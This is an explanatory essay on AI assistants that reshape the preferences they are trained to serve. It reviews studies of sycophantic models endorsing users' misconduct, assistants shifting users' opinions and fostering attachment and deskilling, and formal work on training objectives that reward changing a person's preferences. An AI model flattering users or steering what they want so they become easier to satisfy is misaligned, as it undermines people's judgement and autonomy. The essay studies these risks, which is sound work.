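# AI assistants that shape the preferences they serve, and dependence that users approve of

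## What it means to serve someone's wants, and how influence complicates it

An AI assistant is a program that carries out tasks people give it in ordinary language. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines an advanced assistant as an artificial agent that plans and executes sequences of actions on a user's behalf, in line with the user's expectations. A good assistant is usually thought to be one that gives people what they want. But using an assistant for months may help change what people want, including how much they want to keep relying on it. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people would wish, therefore have to ask whether "what people want" is still a definite target.

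Suppose Ana likes writing her own letters. She writes to an aunt abroad, to old friends and to the council, and she takes care over the phrasing. Her son sets up an assistant on her laptop. At first she uses it only for letters to the council. By spring it is drafting the letters to her friends from a few notes, and after a year she prefers that it write all of them. When her son asks whether she minds, she says she is glad, because the letters go out on time and she has her evenings back.

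Whether the assistant served Ana depends on whether she judges it as she is now or as she was a year ago. She now thinks it did. A year ago, if she could have seen this coming, she might well have said no, because she wanted her friends to hear from her in her own words. Her past and present selves could agree on all the facts, including how many letters went out and who drafted them, and still disagree about whether it was a good year.

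*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case. Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. So far this is only a conflict between what she wanted earlier and what she wants now. The paper then adds influence. Suppose training had rewarded the assistant for Alice's future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health turned out to raise satisfaction more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up eating badly, content, and approving of how it had happened, though her earlier self might be horrified. Ana's case is milder, and in one way harder. She is not ill, she left no instruction for the assistant to override, and nobody can point to a moment when it talked her into anything.

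### Wants, ratings and rewards

A preference is a person's ranking of options or outcomes, and one person holds several kinds at once. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) sorts them into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. Ana wants to be done by nine o'clock, to stay in touch with her friends, to be a person who writes her own letters, and to be loyal. An assistant that drafts everything serves the first want well and perhaps the second, but works somewhat against the third.

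Finding out what somebody prefers is harder than defining it. Economists often infer preferences from choices ("revealed" preferences), while philosophers and some social scientists ask people directly ("stated" preferences). In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) describe weaknesses in both methods: people do not always report honestly, the wording of a question can sway the answer, and choices reveal preferences cleanly only if the chooser is fully rational. Franklin and colleagues prefer a broad definition that includes any mental process, conscious or automatic, that brings about liking or disliking. This breadth is useful for a case like Ana's, because a habit can grow without her ever deciding on it.

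To train a machine on preferences, engineers need them as numbers. A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each thing the assistant does, standing for how well it meets a person's preferences. Training then searches for the way of behaving, or policy, with the highest expected total:

E[ Σ R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ], summed over the steps t = 0, 1, …, H − 1

where s_t is the situation at step t, a_t is what the assistant does, s_{t+1} is the situation that results, R is the reward function and H is the number of steps.

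Nobody can write down by hand the R for a good letter to an aunt, so developers estimate it. In training from human feedback, people compare or rate the assistant's answers, and a second model, the preference model, learns to predict those ratings. The developers then adjust the assistant by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, until its answers score highly with the preference model. Carroll and colleagues describe the general scheme as two phases, learning the reward and then optimising it. Human wants enter this process through the ratings, and each rating depends on the rater's frame of mind at the time. Carroll and colleagues use "cognitive state" for everything in a person that affects how they judge the assistant's actions at a given time, including beliefs, emotions and tastes. Ana could rate the same draft differently on a tired evening than on a free Sunday.

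### Reliance, dependence, deskilling and enfeeblement

People use these words loosely, and the differences matter for what follows.

- **Reliance** is behaviour: letting something else do a task or inform a decision. A driver follows a navigation app to an address she has never visited.
- **Dependence** is reliance that has become hard or costly to end. A courier has built his rounds on the app and would lose half a day's deliveries without it.
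- **Deskilling** is the loss of a particular skill through lack of use. A man who used to cross the city from memory can no longer give a visitor directions.
- **Enfeeblement** is a broad loss of people's competence and of their ability to steer their own affairs, caused by handing tasks to machines. A shopkeeper lets software take over the ordering, the prices, the accounts and the staff rota, until nobody in the shop could run it for a week unaided, or tell whether the software was running it well.

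Reliance also differs from trust. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction as neglected risks of AI, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as the behaviour it affects. The driver may follow the app because she is late, even though she doubts it.

Researchers use terms differently, especially "dependence". *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a study of software engineers, applies the word to any technology that people use routinely because it is useful, efficient or necessary, and does not treat this as bad in itself. By that definition, nearly every office worker depends on email. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) distinguishes overreliance, a failure of judgement in a single instance, such as accepting a wrong answer, from overdependence, a lasting pattern of substituting the machine's processes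 for one's own judgement and learning. In the narrower sense of reliance that is hard to end, a person can depend on an assistant whether it is excellent or poor.

The four conditions also don't have to occur in order. For example, someone with an insulin pump depends on it without having lost a skill, while a retired secretary may have forgotten her shorthand without becoming dependent on anything.

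People also differ in whether they mind being dependent. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of how young adults see AI dependence, one participant whom the study counted as dependent reported going to the chatbot "before actually thinking about the solution". Others said they felt their abilities fading and then lost confidence. The study didn't test their abilities, but some of these users clearly disliked the changes they perceived. Ana likes her reliance on AI. If she would now find it hard to stop, hers is endorsed dependence, meaning dependence that the person, as they now are, approves of. Philosophers disagree about how much such approval settles.

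Her enthusiasm does not show whether she is dependent on the assistant. If she could write to her aunt without it as easily as before, she merely relies on it. To find out, one has to know what changed during the year.

### Three changes that look the same from outside

The assistant's records would show that Ana wrote fewer letters herself and asked for more drafts, while her ratings stayed good. At least three different histories are consistent with those records.

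In the first, Ana's beliefs changed. She had assumed that the drafts would be stiff and that her friends would notice, but the drafts were warm and her friends were pleased. She wants the same things from a letter as before, and has learnt that the assistant can provide them. She may also have learnt something about herself, perhaps that she never much enjoyed composing sentences and that the pleasure lay in having news to tell. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, uses the term preference update for this process, in which a person who was unsure of her own preferences learns more about them through experience. Ana's new beliefs could still be false. If her friends noticed and were too polite to mention it, she is glad because she wrongly believes they didn't.

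In the second history, Ana's values changed. A year ago it mattered to her that the words were her own, and now it doesn't, though she made no discovery that explains the difference. Russell reserves the term "preference change" for changes like this, which don't result from new evidence about what one's preferences are. His extreme examples are drugs and brain surgery, but preferences can also change in much more ordinary ways. Kanwal and Tran review psychological research in which people, after making a choice, came to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less. Later work found the effect mostly where the initial preference was weak or uncertain, and traced it partly to learning and inference, so preference change and preference update are not sharply separated. If Ana was never sure how much she cared about phrasing, a hundred small decisions to leave it to the assistant could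 have led her to stop caring.

The third history needs no change in Ana's standards. She would still rather send letters that she had written well herself, but she is out of practice, a page takes her the whole evening, and it reads flat. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model this mechanism mathematically, using a person's skill θ, between 0 and 1, and the share of tasks that the person hands over. Skill grows with practice and decays with disuse. The share rises whenever the assistant's expected loss is lower than the person's own. In the main version of the model, the loss is (1 − θ)², the squared distance from perfect work. Somebody with a skill of 0.8 has a loss of 0.04 and does better alone than with an assistant at 0.7, which has a loss of 0.09. If that person then delegates heavily for a year, for whatever reason, and their skill falls to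 0.5, the loss on their own work rises to 0.25. Handing tasks over is now the better choice by the same standard they started with. The model includes no preference for delegating, and its standard of good work is fixed from outside. Huang and Vishnoi present the model as qualitative and don't claim that its equations fit real people, so it shows that reliance can grow this way but not how often it does.

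In principle, one could tell the histories apart by testing what would get Ana to write her own letters again. If she did so after learning that her aunt had noticed the difference and minded, her preference had rested on a mistaken belief. If she did so after a month of practice restored her fluency, the cause was lost skill. If neither changed her mind, her values have probably changed. Hardly any developer can run such trials on a user, and a user's choices alone are not enough to identify the cause. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that, without normative assumptions, one cannot learn both an agent's preferences and how rational the agent is from observation alone. Ana could make the same clicks whether she was delegating wisely or was misinformed.

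This distinction affects whether the assistant served Ana. If she only gained true beliefs, the earlier Ana would probably agree with the later one once she had the same information, so no conflict remains. If her skill faded, the earlier Ana could accept that delegating is sensible now and still object to how it became sensible. She never asked to lose the ability, even though the assistant met every request she made. The two lack a common standard for settling their disagreement only if her values changed. Real cases will mix these changes, because one can cause another. People on average prefer activities that they find easy, as Franklin and colleagues note, so losing a skill can also change what someone likes.

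### The assumption that preferences stay fixed

Most work on alignment sets these complications aside. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), the dominant approach in theory and practice defines values by human preferences, and its proponents list preference change among its unsolved problems. Carroll and colleagues write that existing techniques model a person's preferences with a single, static reward function.

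The formula above uses the same R to score the first letter and the last. It therefore assumes that the person's preferences do not drift over time and that nothing the assistant does will change them. If only the first assumption fails, the problem is minor, and developers could reduce it by collecting new ratings now and then. If the second fails, the problem is more serious, because the assistant's choices also help determine the preferences by which its work will be judged. Neither assumption does much harm in a short task, such as converting a file. Both seem most harmful when an assistant works with one person for years.

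Russell was among the first to make this argument against AI systems in particular. His example was software that selects social media content, usually to maximise clicks. He argued that such software scores better by changing users than by learning what they like and showing them that. His reasoning was that more predictable users are easier to supply with items they will click on, and that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. He also blamed these systems for, among other things, the resurgence of fascism, a claim that would need far more evidence than the few paragraphs he gives it. His argument about the objective does not depend on that claim, because an objective of maximising clicks favours any change in users that brings more clicks.

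Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. This helps when preferences are unknown, but it helps less when they change in response to the machine, as he acknowledges. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he asks whether a machine should serve a person as they are in 2022, as they will be in 2035, or some average of the two, and warns that it might gradually mould the person's preferences until they are easier to satisfy. His shorter essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* distinguishes the philosophical problem of how to decide on behalf of someone whose preferences change from the practical problem of ensuring that AI systems have no incentive to change them.

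Russell argues in *Human Compatible* that it is impossible to forbid any change to people's preferences, because having a useful robot helper is itself likely to affect what they prefer. Ana's case supports this, since having an easy alternative to a long evening's writing altered her choice before anyone tried to persuade her of anything. A ban would be unattractive even if it were possible, because children have to acquire most of their preferences from somewhere, and Russell expects later generations to find some present attitudes repulsive, such as those toward the treatment of animals. He looks instead to meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have or how they may be changed.

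Franklin and three colleagues, including Stuart Armstrong, generalised the criticism in 2022. They wrote that any attempt to align AI with human preferences is "futile" without acknowledging that AI can change those preferences. They called for a new discipline to study this and sketched a causal diagram for it, with arrows between a person's preferences, behaviour, capability and "choice architecture", meaning the surroundings in which the person chooses. Ana's year fits this diagram. The assistant changed her surroundings, so she wrote less. Writing less weakened her skill, and then both the new habit and the weaker skill influenced her preferences, which shaped what she did next. The evidence for each arrow comes from behavioural research on other subjects, so the diagram shows where influence could occur but doesn't measure how strong it is for AI assistants.

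Teachers, friends and advertisers change what people want all the time, and Kanwal and Tran point out that moral education and public health campaigns do it on purpose, often with good reason. Influence alone therefore cannot be the objection to AI assistants. But a friend who talks Ana out of writing letters was not selected from thousands of possible friends for how satisfied she would be afterwards, whereas training selects an assistant's behaviour in roughly that way. It tries out many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well, so if the score depends on Ana's approval, behaviour that makes her easier to please has an advantage, whether or not anyone intended it.

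## How using an assistant changes the wish to use it

Agreeing with people is one of the easiest ways to please them. Researchers call an assistant sycophantic when it flatters its users, or endorses what they say and do more than the facts warrant. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common sycophancy is and how a single interaction with a sycophantic model affects people, including whether they want to use such a model again.

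Cheng and colleagues first gave everyday requests for advice to eleven widely used models and compared the replies with human ones. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned 48% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, using only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

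Three experiments followed, with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves on the wrong side of a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight turns with a model that was randomly assigned to endorse or disapprove of their conduct. Those who got the endorsing model were about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been in the right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Participants also thought the endorsing model's answers were better, trusted it more, and rated their likelihood of returning to it with similar questions 13% higher.

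Because the assignment was random, the replies caused these differences. The experiments establish a stronger wish to return, stated just after one encounter, but not the hard-to-end reliance that the word "dependence" in the title suggests. The 13% is also difficult to interpret because the experiments compared endorsement only with criticism, so some of the gap may come from people avoiding a model that had just told them they were wrong. A comparison with neutral replies might have settled this, but Cheng and colleagues report that people often took neutral replies as agreement.

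Flattery seems to work partly because people mistake it for information. Participants often described the endorsing models as "objective" or "fair", and endorsement had more effect on those who saw their adviser as objective. Someone who wants to come back for that reason has acquired a false belief about the adviser, and may not like flattery any more than before. Being told that an AI wrote the reply didn't protect people either. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI, though an AI had written all of them. Participants trusted the supposed human more and were more willing to return to them, but endorsement changed participants' views of their own conduct about as much in both groups.

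### Opinions that move towards the assistant's

People like agreement about public questions as well. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 participants talk with OpenAI's GPT-5 for three to five minutes about a topic such as whether space exploration is worth the money. They first recorded each participant's opinion, then randomly assigned the model to argue for or against. Participants found the model more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive when it argued for the view they already held.

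Eder and colleagues also varied the model's personality, expecting outgoing people to prefer an outgoing assistant and reserved people a reserved one. Matching had weak effects or none, and introverts rated the introverted model as less trustworthy and less competent. People therefore preferred an assistant that shared their views but showed little preference for one that shared their personality. They gave their ratings after a single short chat, and the researchers did not record whether they went on to use the model that agreed with them more often.

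An assistant can come to agree with its user by adopting the user's opinion or by moving the user towards its own. There is experimental evidence of the second. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set up to favour one answer. The assistant shifted the opinions in their posts towards that answer, as judged by 500 independent readers, and also the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

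A later study from Cornell University tried the same with more divisive subjects, including the death penalty, and with suggestions that appeared as people filled in a survey. According to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, attitudes moved towards the position in the suggestions even among people who used none of the suggested text. Most participants didn't think the suggestions were biased and didn't notice that their own thinking had changed. Neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor telling them about it afterwards helped, said Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies.

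Together, these findings suggest a loop in which the assistant shifts a person's opinions, the person then finds that it agrees with them, and they like it more as a result. Randomised experiments support each half of the loop, but none tested the two in sequence. The loop also requires the shift in opinion to last until the next conversation, which a survey taken straight after the writing task can't show.

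### Attachment, and the gap between wanting and liking

Psychologists distinguish between liking something, which is the pleasure a person gets from it, and wanting it, which is the drive to seek it out or keep doing it. The two usually go together, but a person with an addiction can keep pursuing something they enjoy less and less. A rating given after a pleasant chat with an assistant mostly measures liking, while a habit of going back could depend more on wanting.

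For a trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They used Llama-3.1-70B, whose internal workings are open to researchers, and trained a "steering vector", a pattern that can be added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity, to make its behaviour more or less relationship-seeking. By varying the vector's strength, they made five versions, ranging from one that was formal and distant to one that joked, claimed feelings and experiences of its own, and confided in the user. They randomly assigned each participant to one of these versions, to conversations about either personal and emotional matters or British policy, and to a model that either could or could not draw on earlier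 conversations.

After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the warm versions less engaging than before and the cold ones more so. Helpfulness ratings for the two barely differed at any stage.

Wanting, however, increased over the month. Participants reported each week how sad they felt when the conversations ended. This sadness rose for everyone, faster in the warm groups, and averaged about 6 points higher with the warm versions. People who had talked to a warm version also finished the month with a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future, by nearly 6 points. Growing attachment is no cause for alarm in itself, but over the same weeks participants' sense that the model understood them declined. In a good friendship, understanding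 may deepen even as excitement wears off.

The trial is the best available evidence that an assistant's manner can change how much people want such an assistant. It is less conclusive about how strongly they wanted it. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, and some of it may be ordinary regret at something ending. To measure behavior as well as self-report, Kirk and colleagues let participants spend some extra time saying goodbye to the model at the end. A surprising 44% did, but on average the warm groups were no more likely to do so than the cold ones. The schedule also fixed how often people talked to the model, so the trial couldn't show whether anyone would choose to talk more.

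Averages can hide people who respond strongly, so Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by how their own liking and wanting had changed. In 23% of them, wanting rose while liking fell, which they treat as a possible sign of dependency forming. Some of those people will have shown this pattern by chance, because the weekly ratings are noisy, so comparing groups is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, and about one more for every 11 when the warm version was combined with emotional topics.

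Emotional topics raised reported reliance by almost 9 points over political ones, while a warm manner raised it by less than 3 points over a cold one. Kirk and colleagues' measure of reliance included wanting to discuss problems with the model between sessions and acting on its advice. Part of the effect of topic may therefore come from how they measured reliance, since a conversation about one's marriage produces more advice to act on than a conversation about tax policy.

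Attachment was greatest at a moderate level of warmth and lower at the highest level, which apparently put people off. Giving the model a memory of earlier conversations had hardly any effect on liking or attachment, although participants clearly noticed it. Warmth improved people's mood during conversations, but this effect shrank over the weeks. After a month, warmth had no detectable effect, good or bad, on loneliness, depression, anxiety or general wellbeing.

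The two measures conflict, which is awkward for anyone who wants an assistant to serve people's wants. The warm versions lost their lead in the ratings, but demand for warmth grew when people were asked what they would like in future. A developer could truthfully report either result as what users want.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports another four-week trial, run by a team from MIT and OpenAI with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages. The team assigned people to use text or voice with a ChatGPT-like assistant and to have different kinds of conversation. In the revised analysis, none of these assigned conditions had a main effect on outcomes such as loneliness and emotional dependence. Choosing to use the chatbot more, trusting it more and feeling more drawn to it all predicted worse outcomes. The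 team did not assign participants to heavy or light use, so the trial does not show that heavy use causes dependence, although people often describe it that way. People who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have turned to the chatbot more. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial also offers no comparison with a month without one.

### Skills that fade or never form

A person can also come to rely more on an assistant without feeling anything for it, as Ana may have done because she was out of practice. Nearly all the experiments test whether handing over a task weakens what a person can do alone, which is the first step in that process.

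In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks that required Trio. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant that could write a complete, correct solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and the assisted group scored 17% lower. The gap was about three quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for a study of learning, though the estimate is rough with 26 people in each group. On average, the assistant didn't save a significant amount of time.

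Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant. Four participants delegated everything and finished fastest, in about 19 minutes on average, but scored 39% on the quiz. Seven asked only conceptual questions, fixed their own errors and scored 65%. Two had the assistant write the code, then asked it questions about what the code did, and scored 86%. Another four began with a question or two but ended by handing over all the code, so their reliance grew within half an hour. They averaged 35%. The groups are tiny and people sorted themselves into them, so these results can't show that the habits caused the scores.

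The quiz covered concepts that participants had used only minutes earlier, as Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, notes in its summary. The experiment therefore shows people failing to learn a new skill. Ana's problem is different, since she could write letters before. Shen and Tamkin cite a study closer to her case, in which Wu and colleagues had people write texts such as welcome emails and performance reviews with AI help. The help improved their work, but the improvement didn't carry over to later tasks they did alone. They gained nothing lasting from the help, though this doesn't mean they lost anything.

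*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,222 people in total, on how people handle fraction problems and reading comprehension after losing an assistant's help. In the first, some participants had GPT-5 for twelve fraction problems and then, without warning, had to do three more alone. They solved 57% of those three, against 74% in the group that had worked unaided throughout. They also skipped more of them, 20% against 11%. There was no penalty for a wrong answer, so a skip meant that the person had decided not to try.

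Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in this first experiment. They excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, a test that weak participants could pass only if they had the AI. The second experiment, with 585 people after exclusions, used a pretest instead. The AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the unaided group 77%, a smaller gap than before but still statistically significant. The AI group also skipped more problems, 10% against 7%, but that difference was no longer significant. The lower scores were concentrated among the 61% who reported using the AI mainly to get answers, who solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints did about as well as the unaided group. However, a few people in the AI group who reported not using it at all solved 89%, far more than people who had no AI to use. The AI can hardly have taught them anything,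 so the differences between kinds of user must come partly from the people themselves.

These participants missed practice that the others got, and perhaps also lost some patience, but ten minutes is too short to forget how to subtract fractions. Liu and colleagues suggest that people come to expect immediate answers. This is plausible, and it would directly affect the wish to rely on an assistant, because effort that used to feel normal would now feel like a burden. A simpler explanation is that any task feels worse just after help is taken away, in which case the effect could be gone by the next morning.

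The harm isn't inevitable. Liu and colleagues cite work by Bastani and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 help during maths practice left high school students worse at working alone, and that a version designed as a tutor reduced some of this harm. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026) reports a field experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school students. Those who had AI support moved through their practice more slowly and attempted fewer questions than those who used the same platform without it, so the support wasn't a shortcut.

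The evidence for the second step, from weaker skill to more delegation, is thin. Shen and Tamkin mention an observational study of a programming course, by Poitras and colleagues, in which less proficient students were more likely to seek AI help. That is consistent with the loop, but it could also be that weaker students have always asked for more help. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) comes closer to testing the step. Its participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. People used the AI more when it was easier to consult, and those who asked for it did worse at the end. But this experiment, like the fraction experiments and the Trio study, ended with a test without AI. None of them gave people the assistant back to see whether those whose performance had declined now used it more.

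### Trust in one's own judgement

Someone who watches an assistant do well may start to doubt her own answers. She checks them with it more often, so she has fewer chances to find out that she was right. This is the route to reliance with the weakest evidence. Shen and Tamkin cite a survey by Lee and colleagues in which knowledge workers reported less confidence and less effort when they used generative AI, but they warn that such surveys may not capture cause and effect. People who were already unsure of themselves may use AI more.

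Some evidence suggests that assistants can make people more confident rather than less. A Microsoft review of AI and learning (2025) describes students who are overconfident about their mastery of a skill. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, endorsement made people surer of themselves. These are different kinds of confidence, so a person could be surer that she was right to quarrel with her sister and less sure that she can write a decent letter. Overconfidence can also increase reliance, because people who don't notice a skill declining have no reason to practise it.

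Programmers who used the assistant in the Trio study were partly aware of its effect on them. They reported learning less than the others did, and they had learnt less. Such awareness can also discourage use. Shen and Tamkin cite surveys by Pan and colleagues in which students hesitated to use AI coding tools because they worried about becoming dependent on them. So far, nobody has shown in an experiment that using an assistant lowers people's trust in their own judgement and that this makes them use it more.

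### Habit, and coming to like what one has chosen

For a habit to form, an action only has to be easy and repeated. The puzzle experiment supports the first condition, since people used the assistant more when it was easier to access. Shen and Tamkin found something similar by accident. In their first pilot study, 35% of the programmers told to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did in a second pilot with stricter warnings. All of them had used such tools before. This may have been habit or a reasonable way to earn a flat fee with less work, and the pilots can't distinguish between the two.

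Repetition might also produce liking, or at least tolerance. The clearest sign comes from the cold versions of the model in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Although nothing about these versions was meant to win users over, people found them a little more engaging with every session and felt sadder each week when the conversations ended. Familiarity could explain this, but so could learning how to get good answers from the model, which would be a change in belief rather than in taste. Every participant had a month of conversations, so there was no comparison group for this trend.

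The sunk-cost effect may also keep people using an assistant. Kanwal and Tran review older studies of this effect, in which people who have put time or money into something persist with it even when stopping would be better. A meta-analysis found the effect across many economic decisions. If it extends to assistants, the hours Ana has spent correcting drafts and explaining who her friends are would give her a reason to stay, regardless of how good the drafts are. This is an extrapolation, because the research concerned investments and projects, and nobody has run the equivalent experiment with an AI assistant.

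### How long the changes last

A wish to rely on an assistant would matter little if it disappeared within a week, but the experiments on flattery and on shared opinions measured their effects immediately after a single encounter. The programmers in the Trio study spent at most 75 minutes on the whole procedure. The longest trials that measured attachment or dependence ran for four weeks.

Much longer records exist for skill. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Since anyone on the site could use AI, Yao linked its records to the entry lists of two contests that forbid AI and supervise entrants in person. The patterns fit the idea that programmers who use AI alongside practice keep acquiring skill and qualify for such contests, while those who use it in place of practice do not, even though both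 groups can submit the same work on the site. The data are observational, come from an unusually able and motivated group, and concern what people could do rather than how much they wanted help.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better evidence is scarce. Controlled studies can measure whether people are learning, but only in small groups over short periods. Companies' usage records cover enormous numbers of people and show what they do with AI, but not what they could still do alone. The paper therefore doesn't claim that AI is eroding learning at scale. Evidence about people's wish to rely on AI has the same gap, because a record that someone came back doesn't show whether they could comfortably have stayed away.

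Alongside the main trial, Kirk and colleagues had 1,506 other people hold a single conversation with one of the models and answer questions again a month later. By then, those who had talked to a warm version were no more inclined to seek AI companionship than those who had talked to a cold one. But the people who talked to a model every weekday were last measured at the end of their month of conversations, before the effect had time to fade.

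## Which version of the person should the assistant serve?

If Ana's wish to rely on her assistant lasts, a developer who wants the assistant to serve her has to decide whether to count the scores of her earlier self or her present one. Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical model that makes this choice explicit, used it to compare eight ways of choosing, and found a problem with each.

### A model with more than one reward function

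Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov Decision Process, a model with a set of world states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a single reward function. The Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, gives the person a state as well. It has five parts:

- S, the states of the outside world, such as which letters are waiting for a reply.
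- Θ, the cognitive states the person can be in. A single one is written θ.
- A, the actions open to the assistant.
- T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t), the probability of the next world state and the next cognitive state, given the present ones and what the assistant does.
- R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), a separate reward function for every θ.

The assistant's action affects the next θ through T, so the assistant helps determine which version of the person will judge it one step later.

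Each R_θ also covers situations the person is not in. In the example that Carroll and colleagues use most, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, and his assistant can turn him into a believer by showing him some. Bob now gives −100 to being shown them and +10 to being left alone, and he applies these scores even to a future in which he has become a believer. As a believer, he would give +100 to being shown them and −100 to being left alone, and he would apply those scores even to a time when he had stopped believing.

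A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it has the highest expected total of R_θ over the whole period. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every θ that the person could reach. Bob's case is ambiguous because one version of him never wants the theories and the other always does. Two versions of a person can give different scores without ambiguity, as long as some policy is optimal for both. A case can also be ambiguous even if the person never changes. Bob the believer counts even if he never comes to exist, because the assistant could have created him.

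Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function in a given cognitive state as whatever the best available learning technique would produce if someone applied it to the person in that state. Such a technique picks up moods, hunger and false beliefs along with values. They think it would be odd to say that a man's reward function has changed because he has just had breakfast and doesn't want another, but they leave the modeller to decide which changes count.

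Where the modeller draws this line matters for the three histories of Ana's year. If only her beliefs changed, one reward function is enough, provided that the model scores everything by correct beliefs. One is also enough if only her skill changed, provided that the model records skill as part of the world state. If her values changed, the model needs a second reward function. The discussion from here on assumes that they did.

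### Ana's year in numbers

Each step is a month of letters. In state A, Ana wants to write them herself. In state B, she wants to rely on the assistant. The assistant can either write the letters or leave them to her, and each version of Ana scores these actions as follows.

| | Take over | Leave her to it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana in state A | −2 | +1 |
| Ana in state B | +3 | −1 |

She starts in A. Each month the assistant either takes over, which puts her in B the next month, or leaves her alone, which puts her in A. The numbers are invented and the changes are far too quick, but the example is enough to show what a rule implies. Leaving her alone every month is the best policy by A's scores, and taking over every month is the best by B's, so her case is normatively ambiguous.

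Leaving Ana to write her own letters is also the inaction policy, which shows how her wants would have developed without the assistant's help. Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences a person if it changes the probabilities of her future cognitive states compared with inaction, and that an objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best under it influences the person. Influence in this sense includes side effects. If an assistant takes over Ana's letters simply because its drafts are good, and her wants change as a result, it has influenced her even though nothing in its training aimed at changing them.

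In the table below, r_θ(t) is short for R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), H is the number of months, sums run over t = 0 to H − 1, and P₀ is probability under inaction.

| Objective | What the assistant maximises | Motive | What it does with Ana, starting in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | E[Σ r_θ(t)], with θ = θ_t, her state in that month | The person living through a moment should judge it | Takes over if H is 3 or more |
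| Final reward | E[Σ r_θ(t)], with θ = θ_H, her state at the end | People judge best in hindsight | Takes over, even if H is 1 |
| Initial reward | E[Σ r_θ(t)], with θ = θ_0, her state at the start | If later changes don't count, there should be no gain in causing them | Leaves her alone, but takes over every month if she starts in B |
| Natural shifts reward | E[Σ_t Σ_θ P₀(θ_t = θ) r_θ(t)] | She may grow, but as she would have grown anyway | Leaves her alone |
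| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies under which her states develop as under inaction | Rule out influence, then please her month by month | Leaves her alone |
| Myopic reward | E[r_θ(t)] for the present month alone, with θ = θ_t | An assistant that ignores the future can't plan to change her | Leaves her alone in A, takes over in B, so it doesn't start dependence but sustains it |
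| Privileged reward | E[Σ r_θ(t)], with θ fixed by the designer | One state is the right judge | Leaves her alone if the designer picks A, takes over if B |
| ParetoUD | No single sum: every θ must score the policy at least as high as inaction, and no other such policy may be better for one θ and as good for the rest | Act only where every version of her gains or loses nothing | Leaves her alone |

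"UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, the condition that no version of the person prefers inaction. Carroll and colleagues link several of these objectives to training methods already in use. For example, they link real-time reward to recommender systems.

Under real-time reward, if the assistant takes over every month, Ana in A scores the first month −2 and Ana in B scores each of the other H − 1 months +3, for a total of 3H − 5. If it leaves her alone, the total is H. Taking over therefore scores lower over two months (1 against 2), but higher over three (4 against 3) and over a year (31 against 12). Under final reward, Ana's objection doesn't count at all. After one month of taking over, she is in B and looks back on the month with a score of +3, while after a month of being left alone she is in A and gives it +1.

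### Adding up the scores of different selves

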